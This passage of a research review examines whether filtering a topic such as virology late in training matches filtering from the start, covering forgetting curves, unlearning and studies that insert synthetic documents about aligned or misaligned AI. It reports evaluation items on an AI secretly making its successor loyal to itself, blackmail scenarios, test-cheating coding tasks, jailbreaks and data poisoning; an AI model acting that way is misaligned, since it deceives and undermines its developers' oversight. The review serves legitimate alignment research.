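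The scale also varies, with the OLMo-7B line reaching zero at a Λ of about 6, while the query–page pairs were half forgotten at 0.42. The model's starting point seems to matter, since Marek and colleagues found that small models pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less English when they later learned Spanish. Weight decay also matters. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that a finished model's loss on earlier training batches depends mainly on how fast weight decay replaces old updates.

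In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), models learning new facts first lost recall of old ones, then regained some of it without any replay. Recall was lowest at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts, even when the number of steps to reach that point varied threefold. Higher learning rates made the drop deeper. Since Λ can only grow, it cannot describe a recovery. Λ is still a better guide than step count for comparing runs of the same model on similar text, but a threshold from one experiment does not apply to another.

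### From one inserted fact to a whole topic

The logarithmic curve already implies that old knowledge fades more slowly than new knowledge. In the OLMo-7B example, the model loses 73% of a fresh gain in the first 2,000 steps. If it last saw the fact 10,000 steps earlier, it loses only another 2% of the original peak over the next 2,000 steps, although by then only 10% of the peak is left.

A model's knowledge of a topic is the sum of many exposures of different ages. Banaei and colleagues found that such contributions add up almost exactly. The average gain in log-probability per token was 0.023 for scientific papers inserted once, 0.159 for those inserted eight times and 0.726 for those inserted 32 times. Suppose that the model met a fact about influenza at regular intervals until the end of pretraining, and that each exposure fades along the OLMo-7B line. Let x be the length of the filtered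 run as a share of the 25,000 steps it takes a single exposure to disappear. The share of the accumulated gain that survives is then

1 − x(1 + ln(1/x)).

The table applies this to four runs discussed earlier. It scales their step counts by learning rate, so 2,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ count as about 250 steps at the rate used in the OLMo-7B experiment.

| Run without the topic | Gain left from one fresh insertion | Gain left from regular exposure |
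|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 94% |
| 11,921 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 77% |
| 2,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 67% |
| 11,921 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 9% |

The same run can therefore erase half of a new fact but very little of one that appeared throughout pretraining. The last row weakens the thesis, however, because if these assumptions hold, a long run at a full pretraining learning rate would remove most of even a well-rehearsed topic. The true losses may be smaller, since the line reaches zero at 25,000 steps, when OLMo-7B still had 13% of its accuracy gain. The calculation also ignores any support from the retained text. It is a rough estimate that nobody has tested on a real topic.

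Repetition helps the model learn a fact better at first, but it does not stop the later decline, as the questions repeated 144 times show. Spacing the repetitions helps more. Bordt and colleagues found that the model remembered questions spread evenly through training best, even better than those concentrated near the end. *When to Review* (2026) found a related benefit in continued pretraining, where reviewing old material on a schedule preserved more of it than replaying it uniformly. Documents on a topic such as virology appear throughout pretraining, so they are already spaced out, but the direct evidence for this benefit comes from exam questions in small models.

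The evidence that teaching a fact in varied wording helps it survive later training is weaker than commonly believed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model an invented fact, followed by ten others. Teaching the first fact with 24 varied examples instead of one repeated statement made no clear difference to how well it survived. Teaching the later facts with varied examples, however, raised accuracy on the first from about 8% to about 46%. Variety may not be the cause, because repeated statements move the parameters further and the study did not control for the size of the updates. Either way, the result gives some reason to expect prior knowledge to persist through training on filtered web text, which is far more varied than the study's examples.

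Varied training helps a model answer new questions. Xu and colleagues gave each of 3.8 million web pages 16 training examples, using either two queries eight times each or 16 different queries once each. On queries it had never seen, the model found the right page 30.6% of the time after varied training and 18.6% after repeated training. A model that learned about influenza from many kinds of documents probably has more ways to recall the same fact, so it might lose one and still answer an exam question correctly. None of these experiments tests that directly.

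A model can also retain some knowledge of a fact when it fails to answer questions about it. In O'Neill's experiments, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained for facts that the model could no longer use to answer any question. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact taught later. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn the old facts quickly, so the remaining gain is evidence of a trace in the probabilities but does not show that the knowledge is recoverable.

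Links between the topic and the retained text may matter most, but they have been tested least. Virology shares its vocabulary and many of its facts with genetics, medicine and cell biology, while an invented topic such as the fortieth government of Mars has few such connections. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers, the log-probability of other papers that they never inserted rose by 0.042 per token. The inserted papers gained a further 0.023 from the exposure itself. Much of what a model learns from a document evidently also helps it predict similar documents. But this evidence is indirect, because Banaei and colleagues did not remove a subject and test whether related text preserved the model's knowledge of it.

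Related text in later training does not always fully protect specific facts. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on about 13 billion tokens from one general collection of text and then 49 billion from another. The average loss on the first collection kept improving, so it did not reveal that the model was forgetting some names. These names were common in the first collection and rarer in the second. The model became markedly worse at producing them from context and recovered slowly, even though the second collection had plenty of related text. Because the model was small and the later training was much longer than the first stage, a short run on a large checkpoint may not cause as much forgetting.

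### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge under active unlearning

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compared long-held and recently added knowledge in models that process both images and text. The models had learned real faces and landmarks in pretraining, and invented identities and landmarks in fine-tuning. The researchers applied the same unlearning method, with the same settings, to both kinds of knowledge.

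In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, performance on the fine-tuned material dropped sharply within the first pass through the unlearning data, while performance on the pretrained material declined much more slowly. Chew and colleagues suggest that the two might differ because returning the parameters to their values before fine-tuning would remove the invented identities without harming anything the model knew before. No such earlier state exists for a landmark learned alongside everything else in pretraining. Under certain assumptions about the loss, they prove that removing pretrained knowledge also removes some of the model's other knowledge.

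This supports the view that recently inserted facts do not represent a topic learned throughout pretraining well. The real and invented examples differ in age, number of exposures, variety and links to other knowledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors. The unlearning method also trains directly against its target, whereas filtered text only omits it, so the experiment does not measure how quickly a model would forget the same landmarks if they stopped appearing in its training text.

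## Evidence from released models trained further on newer or restricted text

Extrapolating from inserted facts suggests that a topic learned throughout pretraining should fade slowly when training continues without it. Few groups have tested this on large models to study filtering, but several have trained released models further for other reasons, mostly to update them, and measured the effect on older knowledge.

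### Six models trained on newer web pages

A model's cutoff is the date of the last documents in its pretraining data. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models of one to eight billion parameters on web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection selected for educational content. One run used 6 billion tokens from the highest-rated pages, and another used 40 billion tokens with a slightly lower rating threshold. The original developers had trained these models on roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, so even the longer run added at most about 2% to that total.

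The main test was Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. Öncel and colleagues divided the questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for each possible answer, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores poorly. Five of the six models improved on the older questions, and the average change across all six was +0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change on the newer questions was +0.043. When the team retrained two of the models, their scores on the older questions changed by only 0.003 and 0.002, so the average gain on those questions is probably not noise. It may be somewhat overstated, though, because the team tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best.

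Many answers to individual questions changed in ways the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of older questions that each model newly answered correctly (gained) or newly got wrong (lost).

| Model | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
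| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Across 191 pairs of measurements from different models and settings, each extra question gained after training came with about 0.6 extra questions lost. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to interference between new facts and old ones, but some of the gains and losses probably come from guessing. If a model guesses at random on 20% of the true-or-false questions both before and after training, it will gain about 5% of the questions and lose about 5% without learning or forgetting anything.

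Part of the average gain may also have little to do with old facts. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions rose by 16.7 points for events before its cutoff and only 12.2 for events after it, which is odd if the model was mainly learning facts from the new pages. Five of the six models also improved, by 0.028 on average, on questions drawn from pages published after the last training page. The training text may have covered some of the same events, but the models probably also got better at this kind of question in general. That improvement could hide a small loss of old facts.

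The more serious confound is rehearsal, because the "newer" text repeated much of what the models had originally learned from. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Earlier crawls had already collected the rest, and FineWeb-Edu removes duplicates within a crawl but not between crawls. Öncel and colleagues credit the improvement on older questions mainly to this repetition. A topic filter would remove the old pages about the topic along with the new ones, so the topic would not get this benefit.

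### A decade of web crawls without replay

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found clear forgetting when they trained models on web pages in chronological order. They used 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then on a smaller number of tokens for each later release, the same number each time. In the longest runs, this later training totaled 330 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion per release. At each stage, some models trained only on the newest month, while others used half their tokens to replay earlier months.

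The table shows how well the three-billion-parameter models from the longest runs predicted text from earlier dates. Each number is the model's log-perplexity (essentially its loss) minus that of a reference model trained on all the months mixed together, so higher numbers are worse.

| Material from earlier dates | Newest month only | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.082 | 0.007 |
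| Wikipedia pages from the crawls | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Names in unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.020 | 0.020 |

A gap of 0.082 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 8% lower than the reference model does. That is modest after 330 billion tokens, but it is an average over every kind of token. An average loss can fail to show that a model has forgotten particular names, as happened in the GPT-2 experiment by Liao and colleagues.

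Among these results, those for NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, come closest to a test of topic filtering. Text about NumPy is most prominent in the earlier crawls. Without replay, models improved on its documentation until 2016 and then got worse until 2024. PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, shows the opposite pattern, since replay uses tokens on pages written before it existed. Knowledge of a subject can evidently fade when the subject's share of the training text shrinks, even if it never disappears from the text. The decline for NumPy took more than 200 billion tokens, far more than a developer would want to use for a method meant to take less compute than retraining.

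### A hundred subjects, studied repeatedly

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three released chat models on a much narrower set of documents. They chose 100 people and places, collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about or mentioning them, and replaced each page with its latest revision. They trained the models on these pages for ten passes using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After each pass, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place.

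The loss on the pages fell steadily, but recall of the facts rose and then fell. OLMo-7B's recall peaked at 49% after the second pass and then declined. In a longer test, the team trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on only the 100 main pages for 100 passes. Its recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth passes and later settled at 20–23%. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes.

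These models forgot facts that were still in the training text, so the cause cannot be a lack of rehearsal and is probably interference. Mousavi and colleagues also traced which internal connections contributed most to recalling the names of heads of state, and many of these changed during the first pass. However, the experiment does not approximate filtered pretraining well, because ten passes through a few thousand pages are much more likely to distort a model than one pass through billions of varied tokens. Answer format may also explain some of the general decline. The team trained chat models on raw pages and then took the first answer letter in each reply, so a model that no longer reliably replied with a letter would score lower.

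### Why the results disagree

Learning rate accounts for some of the disagreement. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at nine rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model's news scores peaked near 3 × 10⁻⁵ and dropped sharply at the highest rate, and scores on older questions suffered more when the rate was too high. Li and colleagues used a peak rate of 10⁻⁴ each month. Gradually lowering that peak over the months shrank the gap on old web pages from 0.082 to 0.058 without replay. Replay at the original rate shrank it to 0.007, so the learning rate was not the main problem.

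The runs also differed greatly in length. If the batch sizes were similar, the cumulative learning rate after the first stage of *TiC-LM* was about 27 to 180 times that of a Gemma run at 3 × 10⁻⁵, depending on which of the two FineWeb-Edu versions one compares. Li and colleagues also ran shorter versions with 110 billion tokens after the first month. In these, leaving out replay worsened the three-billion-parameter model's result on old pages by 0.048, compared with 0.075 in the longer runs. Forgetting grew by about half when the later training tripled, which is roughly the slowing one would expect from the logarithmic curves for inserted facts.

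Overlap with the original pretraining data probably matters more than either. Both groups kept pages that recur from one crawl to the next. But Öncel and colleagues used crawls that began within months of each model's cutoff and covered little more than a year. Li and colleagues' crawls covered eleven years, and presumably fewer of the original pages survive that long. Öncel and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove all overlap, because most developers don't publish their pretraining data. We therefore can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from rehearsal.

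The choice of measure also has a large effect, and the evidence for this is better because Li and colleagues applied several measures to the same models. Leaving out replay raised the loss by 0.075 on general web pages but by only 0.009 on names in unchanged Wikipedia passages. They suggest that the names isolate lasting facts, while the loss on whole pages also reflects things that change over the years, such as formatting.

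Loss can also exaggerate forgetting when fine-tuning changes which subjects a model expects. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made a model more likely to continue "The text is about" with the fine-tuning subject and generally less likely to continue it with other subjects. The model's loss on general web text also rose significantly. When the model was given the topic as context during fine-tuning, those probabilities stayed stable and the loss on general text hardly changed. So part of the rise in loss came from the model expecting other subjects less, not from lost knowledge.

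The effects of overlap and the choice of measure are hard to separate, though. Li and colleagues found that scores on Wikipedia facts often peaked years after the matching crawl, even without replay, so the models may have kept learning those facts from later pages. Overlap and the choice of measure probably explain most of the difference between the two web-crawl studies, and the higher learning rate and longer runs made it larger. The results on 100 people and places seem to differ mainly because the text was so narrow and repetitive.

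### How filtered text keeps rehearsing a topic

Filters miss some text on the topic they are meant to remove. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the labelled test documents on the removed topic. If a topic made up 1% of a corpus and the filter missed 2% of that text, a billion tokens of retained text would contain about 200,000 tokens on the topic. That is twice the amount of medical text that the largest filtered model in *DETER* needed to match its unfiltered counterpart's loss on medical papers, although that model saw its medical text in one concentrated block. The labelled documents were mostly scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the filter may miss more of the topic in forum posts and news stories.

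Other documents mention the topic without being about it. A news report on a bad flu season could contain a single term from the blocklist and remain in the training text. Such mentions probably reinforce the best-known facts but not the specialist ones. Mousavi and colleagues found a similar imbalance even when they trained models directly on updated facts. The models learned the updates about frequently mentioned people and places, at least for a while, but learned little about rarer ones.

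A model can also learn part of a topic from related material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this with chess, where a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must respond to the threat. They trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, the legal reply these models ranked highest was the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on checks as well.

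The models were much worse at the rule itself. In a related experiment, the team left checks in the chess games but never trained the model to predict the replies to them. A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. A model of chemical formulas written as text did even worse. Without training on the symbols that close a ring of atoms, it gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, but two training steps on those symbols raised this to 0.36.

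By analogy, training on cell biology papers should keep a model's general understanding of viruses in use, but it can't teach the model that the influenza genome has eight segments unless the papers mention it. Training on one part of a topic may not even help with closely related parts. When Marosi and Antal trained a small model to answer knight checks in chess, which no piece can block, the probability it gave to legal replies to those checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal replies fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

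They also derived how much a partial filter leaves behind. If training keeps a fraction f of the examples of a skill, then at the same level of general progress the model's odds of a correct answer are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model that trained on all the examples and odds(0) to one that trained on none. In their more advanced chess models, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1). Letting 2% of the examples through would raise that to about 3.5%, more than double what a perfect filter would leave. The formula fitted chess closely and several other skills only roughly, so it is a loose guide to virology at best. It also describes models that had to learn the skill from the leaks. A checkpoint that already knows the topic only needs reminding, and the same leaks could well go further.

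### Training on the retained data alone

Unlearning researchers usually divide their data into a "forget set" and a "retain set", and some report the results of training a model further on the retain set alone. This is the nearest equivalent to training on filtered text, though at a much smaller scale.

Such training can even raise scores on the withheld material. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, yet its accuracy on the questions it had not seen rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the test that help a model guess. Some of the gain could also have come from training on other questions about the same authors, since each author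 had ten. A model can therefore score better on withheld questions without having known anything about their subject beforehand, so a stable or rising score after filtered training does not prove that old knowledge survived.

The results also depend on how a test scores answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-Bio. The models recovered about the same accuracy as before unlearning when scored on the probabilities of the answer letters, but much less when scored on the probabilities of the answers' full text. A test of late filtering should therefore include a cloze version like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

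Fine-tuning on retained data can also restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who used the unlearning method RMU to reduce a model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, provide a larger comparison, though they measured harmful behaviour, not factual recall. They fine-tuned four chat models solely on a set of 52,000 medical instructions, then asked the models harmful questions, both plainly and inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that drew a harmful answer before and after the medical training, for two sets of plain questions and two sets of jailbreaks.

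| Model | Plain, set 1 | Plain, set 2 | Jailbreak, set 1 | Jailbreak, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.0 → 16.0 | 8.8 → 19.4 | 52.5 → 48.6 | 51.1 → 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0 → 9.0 | 4.6 → 18.9 | 18.1 → 60.3 | 10.2 → 58.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.0 → 11.0 | 0.9 → 18.9 | 14.2 → 39.2 | 11.1 → 52.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0 → 6.0 | 0.9 → 13.4 | 29.2 → 45.9 | 26.6 → 45.6 |

Training on acceptable medical text generally made the models less safe, raising the rate of harmful answers in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The text contained no examples of refusing harmful requests, and the models became less likely to refuse while remaining able to produce harmful answers. The judge rated whether answers were harmful, not whether they were accurate, so the models could still have lost some factual knowledge.

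Sasaki and colleagues had to train against the unwanted behaviour to remove it. They had the model generate text of all kinds, then trained it to give every token equal probability on that text while continuing to train it on the medical data. This cut the rate of harmful answers to 1% or less, but fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions brought it back up to about 40%.

A model trained from random parameters on the retain set alone scored close to zero on everything, because the dataset was too small to teach it basic language. Training from scratch on a narrow retain set therefore gives no useful baseline.

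### Which examples a model forgets

If leaving a topic out caused the forgetting, we would expect what a model forgets to be related to what it trains on. Jin and Ren (2024) looked for such a relation in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and recorded how much the loss rose on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents, in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

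A simple formula reproduces much of that table. It assigns each task i a strength αᵢ and each document j a fragility βⱼ, and predicts that learning the task raises the loss on the document by αᵢβⱼ. This product alone explains more than half of the variation in forgetting, and adding two more products of the same form explains at least 69%. Some documents are simply easier to forget, largely regardless of what the model learns next. The pattern is simpler in older model families such as Pythia, where three products explain over 88% of the variation, than in OLMo2, where they explain about 65%.

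Similarity between the new task and an old document barely predicted how much of that document the model forgot. Jin and Ren measured similarity by shared wording, internal activity and the dot products of gradients, and every correlation with forgetting was below 0.1 in size. They also tested the first-order formula for interference, which multiplies each document's gradient by the actual change in the parameters, but its correlation with forgetting was −0.003. A whole fine-tuning run is probably too long for that formula to be accurate.

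If a model's knowledge of virology is fragile, its virology scores would drop after almost any further training, so a drop after training on filtered text might not be due to the filter. A control run on unfiltered text would reveal this, and scores on other specialised subjects would also help. However, Jin and Ren's tasks were instruction-following exercises, and nobody has checked whether the same documents are fragile when a model is trained further on filtered web text.

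### Early and late filtering on the same tests

The decisive experiment would train two models on the same corpus, applying the same topic filter from the start of pretraining for one and only near the end for the other, then give both the same tests. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for factual knowledge.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when harmful subjects entered the training text, rather than when they disappeared from it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that a classifier had rated safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added examples of refusals, harmful pages rewritten with explanations of the danger and, in some versions, tags marking harmful text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

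Under ordinary text generation, introducing the material 20% or 60% of the way through training often gave the safest models, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any instruction tuning. On TriviaQA, a general test of factual knowledge, models that received the material from 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training scored 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%, and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. Models that started earlier also saw more of the rewritten text, so these results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

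In a 2023 study cited by Sam and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues used human preferences in pretraining models with about 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than models that received the same kind of correction through fine-tuning. However, the study measured how the models wrote, which can change without any loss of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing whether filtering late in training erases earlier knowledge. They trained models with every combination of their weak and strong filters in pretraining and the final stage. With the weak filter throughout, the model scored 35.3% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and 25.7% on the cloze version. With the strong filter for the final 50 billion tokens, it scored 36.8% and 25.2%. The stronger filter made no clear difference, but the weak filter had already brought the cloze score down to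 about chance, so there was little left to erase. None of their models went from unfiltered pretraining to a filtered final stage.

They have, however, released everything needed to train one: a checkpoint saved after 500 billion unfiltered tokens, the text for the final stage and the filtering code. Training on the remaining 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400 hours on one H100, scaling down from their figure for a full run. Any loss should be measured against that checkpoint's score, because the finished unfiltered model also learned from biology documents in the final stage.

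The comparison should include a relearning test, with the model filtered from the start as the baseline. Marosi and Antal found that chess models never trained on replies to check could learn them with less than 1% of the data an untrained model needed. Quick relearning alone would therefore not prove that the late-filtered model had kept its old knowledge.

The result is hard to predict. Going by OLMo-7B's forgetting curve, a model would keep most of its knowledge of a regularly rehearsed topic through a final stage of this length at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but very little at 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the experiment would be worth running at both rates.

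## Why adding documents imitates a from-scratch run better than withholding them

Late filtering is a poor stand-in for filtering from the start because the checkpoint has already learned what the filter removes. Adding documents avoids this problem if they contain information the model hasn't learned. Briefly continuing training with extra documents can therefore show roughly what effect they would have in a from-scratch run. The estimate can still be wrong about the size of the effect, and in one important case it was also wrong about the direction.

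### The same push from different starting points

Let L(θ) be the average loss on ordinary text and g its gradient. If inserted documents D make up a share ε of the text, the loss becomes (1 − ε)L + εL_D, and each step of plain gradient descent changes by

−ηε[g_D(θ) − g(θ)].

Withholding a topic T that made up a share s of the text changes each step by

+ηs[g_T(θ) − g_R(θ)],

where g_R is the gradient on the retained text. Both expressions hold for a from-scratch run and for a continuation. The only difference is the value of θ.

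In a from-scratch run, g_D and g_T are both large until the model has learned D and T. At a finished checkpoint, g_D is still large if D contains something new, so training on D changes the model much as it would have from scratch. But g_T is now small, because the model has already learned T. Withholding T at this stage therefore removes only small updates, and the effects of the earlier, larger ones stay in the parameters.

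The influenza question shows how large the gap can be. Let z be the log-odds of "eight" against its only rival, meaning the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Training on the answer raises z at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of "eight". If t measures exposure in suitable units, a model that starts at even odds follows

z + eᶻ = 1 + t.

It reaches 90%, where z is 2.2, after 10.2 units. Suppose pretraining supplies those 10.2 units, and a continuation a tenth as long supplies one more unit unless a filter removes it. The table compares this with inserting a new fact, such as the number of segments in an invented virus's genome.

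| Change to the training text | From-scratch run | Continuation of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the influenza fact | 50% instead of 90% | 90% instead of 91% |
| Insert a new fact, 10.2 units of exposure | 90% instead of 50% | 90% instead of 50% |
| Insert a new fact, 1 unit of exposure | 61% instead of 50% | 61% instead of 50% |

Withholding the fact late in training prevents only the small gain the model would still have made. Inserting documents works equally well in both columns because the model starts at even odds either way. However, fitting 10.2 units into the shorter run requires making the documents ten times as common. A tenth of the exposure gives about a quarter of the gain, since the model learns the most from the first exposures.

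Adding text that contradicts an old fact does not imitate ignorance of it either. Documents giving "seven" as the answer would bring the model back to even odds after about 3.1 units, but further exposure would make it confidently wrong.

The example leaves out weight decay, interference and everything else the model learns at the same time. Because g_D depends on all the other parameters, a finished model may learn something different from the same documents than a model still learning grammar would. For simple associations, the starting point seems to matter little at first. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the same model learned inserted samples equally well at different checkpoints, and their effect then faded slowly under clean training.

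### Filtering and inserting text about AI

Tice and colleagues tried both adding documents to the same training text and withholding documents from it. They wanted to know whether a language model learns expectations about how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, and then acts on those expectations.

To measure this, Tice and colleagues had another language model write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers intend. They averaged the score over eight versions of the prompt, which also swapped the order of the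 options.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a stage called midtraining, which raises the learning rate again and uses better text. For one model, a blocklist removed most documents about AI from both stages, 9.3% of the first and 7.9% of the second, and repeats of retained documents replaced them. Two other models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage. These were invented papers, news articles, stories and lectures about AIs that faced the situations in the questions and chose either the aligned action or the misaligned one.

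Each question drawn from articles had about 2,800 documents of each kind, so a model could do well on it by learning something close to the answer from those documents. The 1,503 questions from textbooks had no matching documents, so they are the better test.

Tice and colleagues also tried inserting the documents late. One pair of models received 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining only. Another pair finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. All models then went through the same post-training, first on about four billion tokens of example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, and its last column shows the results without a system prompt.

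| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered from the start | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Aligned documents in the continuation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
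| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned documents in the continuation | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

Filtering from the start lowered the rate on article questions from 45% to 31%. Adding aligned documents throughout lowered it to 9%, and adding misaligned ones raised it to 51%. The misaligned documents had no effect on the textbook questions, so the increase may not reflect a general change in behaviour.

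After post-training, the continuation with aligned documents reached 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for insertion throughout, and it used about a tenth of the synthetic text. It took only about 240 steps and would cost about $63 at the $1.75 per processor-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, compared with about $35,000 for a full run. A developer testing whether documents like these make a model choose aligned actions more often would have got nearly the same result from the short run as from the full one.

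Those 240 steps would barely have changed the model's knowledge of topics missing from the text. They would shrink old updates by about 0.3%, given a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve from a peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴. Tice and colleagues did not test this directly, because every filtered model in the study, including those in the appendices, trained on filtered text in both stages. The study therefore has no model that switched from unfiltered to filtered text to compare with those trained on filtered text from the start.

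The appendices also cover filtering and insertion together. With aligned documents throughout, filtering lowered the rate before post-training from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the rate was 15.6% for the filtered model and 13.2% for the unfiltered one, so the advantage was gone. Tice and colleagues conclude that including good examples matters more than removing bad ones. That may well be right for behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that inserted documents could replace a filter meant to keep facts out of a model.

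Insertion also had side effects that depended on its timing. After post-training, the unfiltered model scored 53% on MMLU, the model with aligned documents inserted throughout scored 51%, and both models with late insertions scored 47%. But on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the unfiltered model scored 85%, both models with late insertions scored 83%, and the model with insertion throughout scored 74%. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

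### How far the effect spread in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test of late insertion using the same synthetic documents. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned ones, with no other text mixed in, and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

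On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The differences between the models mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. The researchers ran seven chat evaluations, including one built from real conversations in which models tend to deceive the user. On five of them, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untouched copy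 on all seven. In tests where the model acts on its own over many steps, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may just make alignment more salient, which would explain why misaligned examples sometimes helped. If so, the content of the inserted text mattered less than its topic, and measuring the content's effect would require a control corpus on the same topic.

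The experiment does not show whether the effects stayed narrow because the documents were unsuitable, reasoning training overrode them, or they were added late. The researchers mention that the effects might better survive reinforcement learning if the documents were added earlier, but they did not test this by pretraining a model. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that commercial models receive.

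### Where late insertion misleads

Adding documents late in training changed the models much more than adding them throughout, at least before post-training. Misaligned documents spread throughout training raised the misalignment rate on article questions by 6 points, while a tenth as many added in the continuation raised it by 29. Using the continuation to estimate the from-scratch effect would have overestimated it almost fivefold.

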